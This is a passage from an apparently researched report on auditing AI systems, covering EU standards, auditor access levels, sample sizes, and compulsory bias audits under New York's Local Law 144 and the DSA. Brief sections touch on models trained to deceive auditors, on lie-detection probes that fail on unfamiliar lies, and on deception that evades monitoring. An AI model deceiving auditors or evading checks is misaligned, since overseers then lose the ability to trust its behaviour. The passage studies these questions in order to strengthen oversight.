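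EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, and in late October 2026 it was still the only one. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It helps a provider comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, but it gives no presumption that a product's data, accuracy or human oversight are good enough. This is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything".

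Drafts of more standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), went out for consultation in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the end of May 2027 for logging. If the logging standard takes about three months to get from adoption to legal effect, as EN 18286 did, it would take effect at the end of August 2027.

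Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the rules for hiring tools and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If there are no further delays, companies would have about three months to adapt to the logging standard. The amended text, also available as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the new requirements as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Tools meant for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stayed the same.

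Haste also has drawbacks. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, published a request for the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry had also covered who gets to take part. Openness and participation matter because the committees are deciding what will count in practice as good enough data or human oversight, and their decisions will affect people who had no say in them.

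### The case against fixed standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that even standards that arrive on time may do harm, mainly because a fixed standard falls behind the technology. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to handle images. An audit standard written for the original version would have missed much of what the later one could do, but the company could still have cited its successful audit.

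A limit can also become a target. If a standard caps a measure of bias and reducing bias costs money, a company has a reason to reduce it only as far as the cap. In the earlier example, the hiring tool with a lower cut-off for group B had an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. The rule gave the developer no reason to aim for 0.90.

Another problem with public tests is that developers can train on them, even by accident. If a standard included 500 invented résumés for checking hiring tools, all 500 might end up in a language model's training data within a few years. The model could then treat those applicants fairly without treating real ones any better. Manheim and colleagues also fear that a company could teach an advanced model to deceive auditors by repeatedly testing it against simple audits and training it until it passes.

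One proposal is for a standing audit standards board like those in accounting. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board regularly issues guidance when companies devise transactions that existing rules don't cover. An AI board would issue similar guidance to auditors, with developers, auditors, regulators and the public taking part. It would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained a model, and adjust the detailed rules as the technology changed. It would also expect auditors to report serious failures even if the company fixed them before release. Readers of the pymetrics audit, for example, would presumably have learned of any problems that the company corrected before publication.

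The proposal is less clear about what the board could demand. Manheim and colleagues first argue that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers. Later they want standards groups to define tests for models, with development or release halted if a model fails. A board that left requirements to lawmakers would resemble the accountants' board, but one that set these tests would have far more power and would need a much stronger case for who chooses its members.

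### What stable rules are good for

Fixed rules have advantages that a flexible board could easily lose. An employer comparing two hiring tools needs figures that both sellers calculated the same way. A regulator who wants to know whether tools have become fairer since last year needs the same measure in both years. Companies also need to know what requirements their systems must meet, which is why CEN-CENELEC count legal certainty among the benefits of harmonised standards. European lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the standards weren't ready, which is a warning about relying on a system without fixed rules.

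Assessments are even harder to compare when their terms are undefined. In September 2026 several large AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai, who has a commercial interest in stricter rules, is surely right that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour.

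Limits that become targets may also be better than no limits. If a developer stops improving a hiring tool at 0.80 because of the four-fifths rule, the tool is still fairer by that measure than one left at 0.61 because nobody set a limit. Tests of a chatbot's resistance to tricks may be out of date within months, but some criteria seem to last much longer. The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, long before employers used machine learning to screen résumés, and auditors can still use it because it concerns what happens to applicants, however the employer chooses them.

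A new board could also add to the confusion it is meant to reduce. A company that sells a hiring agent in Europe and the United States might already want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, AIUC-1 for the agent and CertifAIEd for bias. It might also follow EN 18286 for the EU, because the Commission has not harmonised ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate for it gives no presumption of conformity. Much of the paperwork would overlap, and most of it would not involve comparing outcomes for different groups of applicants.

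Manheim and colleagues share this concern. They complain that nobody can currently decide when a proposal is obsolete, and they hope a board would. But they concede that changing rules can easily produce conflicting standards, that a board would not by itself stop industry from capturing the process, and that its funding and structure are undecided. ISO, IEEE and AIUC would also have to defer to the board, and AIUC's business is built on its own standard.

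They overstate the gap when they write that standards bodies do not exist. ISO and IEC have a permanent committee on AI, which produced ISO/IEC 42006 a few months after their paper appeared. The European committee plans to start on the next version of its fast-tracked standards as soon as it publishes the first version. Neither committee can respond to a new problem in weeks, and neither is likely to issue guidance on a single difficult audit, so a board could still be useful.

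The board could also update some parts of a standard more often than others. For hiring tools, the impact ratio could stay the same for many years to keep results comparable. The test applicants could change every few months and remain secret until after the test, so that developers couldn't train on them. When the board replaced a measure, auditors could report both the old and the new one for a year or two. AIUC-1 already does something a little like this, with a certificate that lasts a year and tests every quarter.

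## What makes an AI system possible to audit

Auditability is the degree to which a system and its records let an outsider reach a well-supported conclusion. It depends on access to the system, records of how people built and used it, data on the people affected, enough cases, and the system staying the same long enough for the result to hold. Even a standard with a clear limit is useless to an auditor who can't get the evidence. For example, an employer may have to keep the impact ratio above 0.8, but nobody can calculate the ratio for women if the employer never recorded which applicants were women.

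*Can AI be Auditable?* distinguishes auditability from transparency, which concerns how much information about a system is available, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. If a company deletes its hiring tool's results every month, an auditor may be unable to check them, even if the company has published the tool's full design. An auditor could still calculate the selection rates of a tool that its own developers don't understand, as long as they kept every score and decision.

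### From queries to company documents

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate results it calculates for each input), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as code, training data and the company's own test results.

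For a hiring tool built on a language model, each level would help with some questions and not others:

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the score change when only the name on a résumé changes? | Did the model cause the change, or a filter around it? |
| Grey-box | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Would a little further training bring back behaviour that the developer removed? |
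| White-box | Would a little further training bring back that behaviour? | Did the developer know about the problem before release? |
| Outside-the-box | Did the developer's own tests find the problem? | How does the finished model treat an applicant unlike any in those tests? |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can find failures this way but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. A model's internals sometimes provide stronger evidence. For example, an auditor who queries a chatbot to learn whether it panders to users' political views will find examples for and against. But if the auditor can't tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit that user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods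 for interpreting activations are still imperfect.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider what an auditor would learn from each thing a company could hand over. Training data may show that a group is missing, but developers can train very different models on the same data. The training procedure can reveal a questionable decision. For example, around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's own data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor who knew about this weighting could have asked Facebook to justify it years before a whistleblower made the problem public in 2021. But neither the training procedure nor the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned weights) determines how the finished model behaves.

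Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access to the trained model, which lets the auditor query it and see its outputs. This exposes less of the company's technology than other kinds of access, and the auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the design. They accept that queries can't reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. Cen and Alur go too far, though, in claiming that a black-box audit's results are guaranteed to match what the system would do in practice. A system may behave differently under test than in use, and a company that controls the connection could send the auditor false answers.

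### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho later studied that kind of cheating in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They measured how much better an auditor performs on three tasks when given more access, data or compute. For each task, they trained a neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times and scored the probe against known answers.

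In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With medium or large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, which the auditor can see without that access.

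The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who, when the auditor asked about one case, returned the model's response to a similar case with the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how likely it was to rate a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Of the model's three internal layers, the one nearest the output added 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing.

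In the third task, the probe had to tell whether a language model was lying. It examined between 100 and 3,000 transcripts from each of four openly available models, some of which had instructions to deceive the user. On the same scale, the probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers. With access to one layer, it reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. But when Goyal and colleagues took the probes with the most data and access and tested them on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data often made this result slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

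A regulator who only wants selection rates should therefore worry more about the number of cases than about access to weights. If the regulator suspects that a company is faking its answers, more queries of the same kind may not help. The exact figures probably won't apply to commercial products, since the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each and the lies came from a research dataset. The results also varied among the four language models, and for one, Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that fixed one level of access for every product could require too much access from some companies and too little from others.

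### Companies' objections to access

Companies that refuse access usually cite trade secrets, privacy and security. Some of these concerns are well founded. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have used ordinary queries alone to work out features of commercial models and extract training data. Training data and applicants' records can contain personal information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that details of a model's safeguards could help attackers, and that evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one developer to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

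Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run analyses there without copying anything. Auditors can also write tests on a mock model with mock data, and the company then runs those tests on the real model and data. For the most sensitive material, auditors can work on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already bind financial auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that show each auditor only what they need, and a staff member to coordinate the work.

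These remedies need further work. It's hard to design a connection that is both useful and safe, because some innocent-looking outputs let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a secure environment that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in production. Still, Casper and colleagues have a good reply to companies that consider any outsider too risky. The companies' own researchers may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

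Even with better security, auditors and developers may disagree about what can be published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes about access, and a mediator could also check whether a disputed passage would reveal a trade secret or only embarrass the developer.

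### Records and data on people

Even with complete access to a model, an auditor can't see what people did with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm that uses an AI agent to summarise and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To check this, an auditor needs records of the emails and the approvals. If the required records are missing, the claim is undecidable.

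Suppose a company that sells a hiring tool claims that a recruiter reviews every rejection, but its log contains 1,000 rejections and only 940 reviews. Recruiters may have skipped the other 60, or reviewed them and forgotten to record it. Even if all 1,000 rejections had matching reviews, staff might have deleted other rejections from the log, so the auditor also has to find out who can edit it.

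Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, which should help auditors check claims about how a system is used. Whether developers record how they built the system depends more on habit. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, the AI industry tends to treat documentation of training data and testing as time-consuming and optional, partly because developers often work on several projects at once. If an auditor asks two years later why they left out some of the data, they may no longer remember.

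Data on applicants' sex and race may also be missing, because employers didn't ask or applicants declined to answer, and New York City's rules don't let auditors infer it. Auditors can instead submit applications from invented people, as in the résumé experiments. This shows whether the tool treats those applicants differently by sex or race, but not how many real women it turned away.

### Enough cases

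Suppose a tool selects 10 of 50 applicants from one group, or 20%, and 25% of a much larger group. The impact ratio is 0.80, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But two or three applicants more or fewer would change the ratio a lot, and that could easily happen by chance. For a selection rate p among n applicants, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the tool selects 10 of 50 applicants from the smaller group, the interval for that group's selection rate runs from about 9% to 31%. If the larger group's rate is exactly 25%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 1.24, so the tool might select the smaller group at about a third of the larger group's rate or favour the smaller group. With 5,000 applicants in the smaller group and the same 20% rate, the impact ratio's range narrows to about 0.76 to 0.84.

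Even with 5,000 applicants, an auditor can't tell whether this tool passes, because the measured ratio is exactly at the limit. Showing that a tool fails would take fewer applicants if its ratio were lower. If it selected 17.5% of the smaller group, a ratio of 0.70, about 890 applicants would be enough to put the whole range below 0.8.

Real data often contain far too few cases per group for an audit to detect gaps reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for models that predict patients' risks, calculated that an audit would detect a true gap of 5 percentage points in error rates 9% of the time with 500 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups in the study's own test data had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. The number of cases needed also varies with the fairness measure.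 *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) advises auditors to take more cases from the group whose results vary more, which isn't always the minority.

When the data can't settle whether a tool complies, the result depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Under the four-fifths rule, 10 selections out of 50 aren't enough evidence to overturn either presumption, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. A company that is presumed compliant also has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, while one that has to prove compliance has a reason to collect more. A standard that sets a minimum ratio should therefore also state which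 presumption applies.

### Products built on another company's model

Pymetrics wrote its own source code, so it could show the code to its auditors. But many companies sell products whose most important parts belong to someone else. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and law on hiring systems assembled from several vendors' software. One vendor's program might extract information from résumés, another's might rank the applicants, and the employer might then set a cut-off score. Each part can look fair alone and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others.

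For example, a vendor might test its ranking software on 1,000 people from each of two groups and find that 500 in each group score above 50. An employer with few vacancies then sets the cut-off at 80. If the scores in group A are more spread out, 100 people from group A might pass but only 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.4. This can happen even though the vendor's test was accurate and the employer changed only the cut-off.

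To find the cause, an auditor would need the vendor's software, the employer's settings and the applicants' details, and may have to ask a different organisation for each. Employers are legally responsible for the outcome but usually can't inspect the software. Vendors often have little demographic data, see little of how customers use their products, and may refuse to take part, citing trade secrecy. Platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may control the applicant data and have no duty to share it. If the ranking software runs on another company's language model, the auditor has to approach that company too. Even an auditor who finds the cause may have trouble getting it removed, because the employer controls the cut-off but only the vendor can change the model.

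An outside auditor who got the necessary material from both the vendor and the employer could test the parts of the system separately and together, as Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend. They also write that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even with full cooperation, but this is true of the vendor or the employer, not of such an auditor. The bigger obstacle is that the parties often have no duty to cooperate. An employer could partly address this before it depends on the product by specifying in its contract what the vendor must disclose, who must correct a biased result and who pays for the correction.

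### When the system changes

Changes to a product can make an audit report out of date even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A developer can change a product's behaviour by editing its standing instructions, loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users' requests to a different model.

Suppose an auditor measures an impact ratio of 0.85 in March and the vendor replaces the model in May. The report is still good evidence about the old version, which could matter to someone who was rejected in April, but it is weak evidence of how the tool treats people in June. Even for the person rejected in April, nobody can rerun the application unless the vendor kept the old version and the employer recorded its settings, which they don't always do.

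A tool's results can change even if its software stays the same. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a tool with acceptable results on 1,000 applications a month may disadvantage a group when a hiring surge brings in 10,000, since the new applicants may differ from the old ones. They recommend an audit at least every quarter, and another after each vendor update or large change in the applicant pool.

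Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. This would catch a new model in May that an annual audit might miss until the following March. But there is no consensus on how large a change must be to count as material. A strict rule could suspend a company's certificate every week, but under a lax one the company could replace most of the product in small steps without triggering a review.

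### Assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI developers. These audits would cover a company's safety and security, including risks such as cyberattacks and stolen models, rather than the fairness of a single product. The costs are rough estimates:

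| Level | What the auditors get | What they could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks of queries to versions of one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between the documents and what staff do, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
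| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, with extensive documents and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
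| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

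Some evaluators have had less time than even an AAL-1 audit is expected to take. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators in a hurry may have to use whatever tests are ready, without time to design their own or rerun tests that fail for technical reasons.

Most of this would be excessive for a startup with one hiring tool, because an auditor can check whether the tool disadvantages women without inspecting the startup's hardware. But it would be just as useful for a fairness audit to state its level of assurance. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company says, while one at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. An employer who reads that a tool's impact ratio is 0.85 would want to know whether the auditor calculated it from the applicants' records or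 copied it from the vendor's spreadsheet.

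## What happened when audits became compulsory

Researchers found few audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools and prescribes the measure, the impact ratio, although it sets no pass mark. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and nearly every company it covers published one, even though auditors have to work out many of the benchmarks themselves. If companies avoid audits because nobody has settled what an auditor should check, the New York law should have produced more audits and the DSA fewer, though comparing two laws is only a rough test.

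These are legal audits, but they deal with matters that an ethical auditor would also examine, such as discrimination and the treatment of children.

### Whom the New York law covers

The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and, after two delays, began to apply it in July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer's tool meets this condition if the employer does one of the following:

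- relies only on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose two employers use the same software to rank résumés, and both make the ranking worth 40% of an applicant's final score. The first splits the rest equally between a test and an interview, so the ranking has the most weight and the law applies. The second gives the remaining 60% to the interview, so it needs no audit as long as it never uses the ranking to overrule the interviewer. Applicants can't tell which employer needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

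A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year, although the vendor usually built the tool and holds the data. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The summary gives each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample if the tool scores them. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories that US employers already report to the federal government, and combinations of the two. The auditor calculates the impact ratios from these rates.

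DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right for candidates to opt out by requesting another selection process. But Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that an employer need not offer one unless some other law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant.

The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation can cost at most $547,500 a year. An employer can comply even if the impact ratio it publishes is very low, but other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published ratio as evidence.

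### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The employers were a random sample from a list mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

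Students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices from the 391 employers. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The students often clicked through more than 15 pages of a website without finding anything. One employer had published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

About 5% of the 391 employers had posted an audit, but this isn't the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of them the law covered. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 employers and 9% if it covered 200. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have a finished audit that it preferred not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"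 for cases like this, where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. They emailed the employers to ask, and 23 of the 26 that replied considered themselves outside the law. One company had stopped using these tools for its New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the limit under the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing business told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though nobody outside the company knows why.

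A lawyer could well have advised a client not to publish an audit that showed a low ratio, because it might invite a federal investigation or a lawsuit, which could easily cost more than the city's fines. The number of published audits therefore understates the number that employers commissioned, and the published ones probably make the tools look better than they are.

### What the New York reports left out

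Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer. They began when the law took effect and had collected 44 reports by 11 auditors by early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or types of job. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate, but much of that software may not count as a decision tool, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke the law.

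In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. An audit with 14 groups, for example, has 14 chances to include a low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

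The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

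s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 women (45%) and half of the men, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women, the women's rate would be 36% if the tool rejected them all and 56% if it selected them all, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. In the reports that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

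Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are extreme cases, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to have all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share of audits whose result depended on people the auditor couldn't classify fell to 28%, which is still large.

The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) uses census figures to show that 8 of 16 combinations of race and sex fall below 2% of New York's population, including Native American men and women, and people of two or more races. A percentage is also a poor guide to whether there is enough data. An auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people from a pool of 100,000 applicants, even though that is plenty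 for a useful estimate, but would have to include a group of six from a pool of 200.

Some auditors had no real applicants to study. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the resulting ratio was unrelated to how the tool treats people.

An employer can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that the reports JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted on HireVue tools contained many identical results, probably because they came from the same analysis. Pfizer's report might therefore have described mostly other companies' applicants.

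By definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 62% of the audits, it was unclear which jobs the tool was used for.

New York's experience suggests that an audit criterion needs more than a fixed measure. The city chose the ratio but gave auditors wide discretion over whose data to use, from which years and for which jobs, so two employers could follow the rules honestly and still publish figures that aren't meaningfully comparable.

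### How the city checked

The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers with no new report may have stopped using their tools, decided that the law didn't apply to them or ignored it. When the study came out, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

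In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the state's auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

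The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. They concluded that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

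The department took those 32 companies from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. The review would have missed an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. If employers were usually caught through reviews like this one, publishing a flawed audit was riskier than publishing none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Among other things, it agreed to monitor whether employers renewed their audits and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for violations proactively, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt still expect more structured enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting,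 which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stronger enforcement.

The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a 17 November alert from the law firm WilmerHale on Levine's first ten months, describes algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Pricing and subscriptions are also high priorities, so employers can't be sure how much of the new capacity will go to bias audits.

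### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The DSA works differently. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. At least once a year, each must pay an independent auditor and provide access to all relevant data. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, such as explaining how its recommender system ranks content, not using profiling to target advertisements at children, and assessing the risks its service poses to society. Companies already published figures about themselves, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that outsiders had long questioned how reliable and complete that information was.

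The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty, as well as an overall opinion. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable. The company then publishes the report, with sensitive information removed. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act.

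The details are in a delegated regulation, which the Commission adopted to supplement the Act. Auditors must state the criteria they used for each duty and run tests if they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but most duties have no numerical threshold. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors therefore have a great deal of discretion.

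This vagueness did not stop the audits. In 2024, 19 platforms and search engines published reports. In 2025 the number covered rose to 23, and all but Temu and XNXX.com published theirs in late November or early December. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in a magazine from KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, compares the two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
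|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 21 of 23 |
| Platforms with at least one negative conclusion or a negative opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Almost every platform did well on most of its duties but got a poor overall result, because there are dozens of duties and failing a few is enough to cause one. Only Wikipedia received no negative conclusion in 2024. In 2025 Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments. Platforms did worst on a fairly concrete duty, which is to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. According to KPMG, 43% of the 2025 reports were negative on that duty.

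Auditors were thus willing to give clients bad news, at least on matters they could check from records. This does not show whether the remaining positive conclusions mean much.

### Audits against the platform's own definitions

The DSA is full of words such as "timely", "frequently" and "reasonable". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports to see how auditors had interpreted these terms. EY, which audited Facebook, mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook management's own definitions where they existed. Its contract with Facebook stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

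For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations within a year, which led to a 24-hour block. It defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. If the correct reading of the law were three violations or 24 hours, a platform that reliably met its own looser definitions could still receive a positive audit conclusion.

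Holznagel argues that auditors can't assess compliance with a law without first deciding what it requires. He reads the delegated regulation as allowing them to use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of its duties. He accepts that auditors might then disagree about what the law means, and compares them to courts of first instance, whose disagreements can help settle a question.

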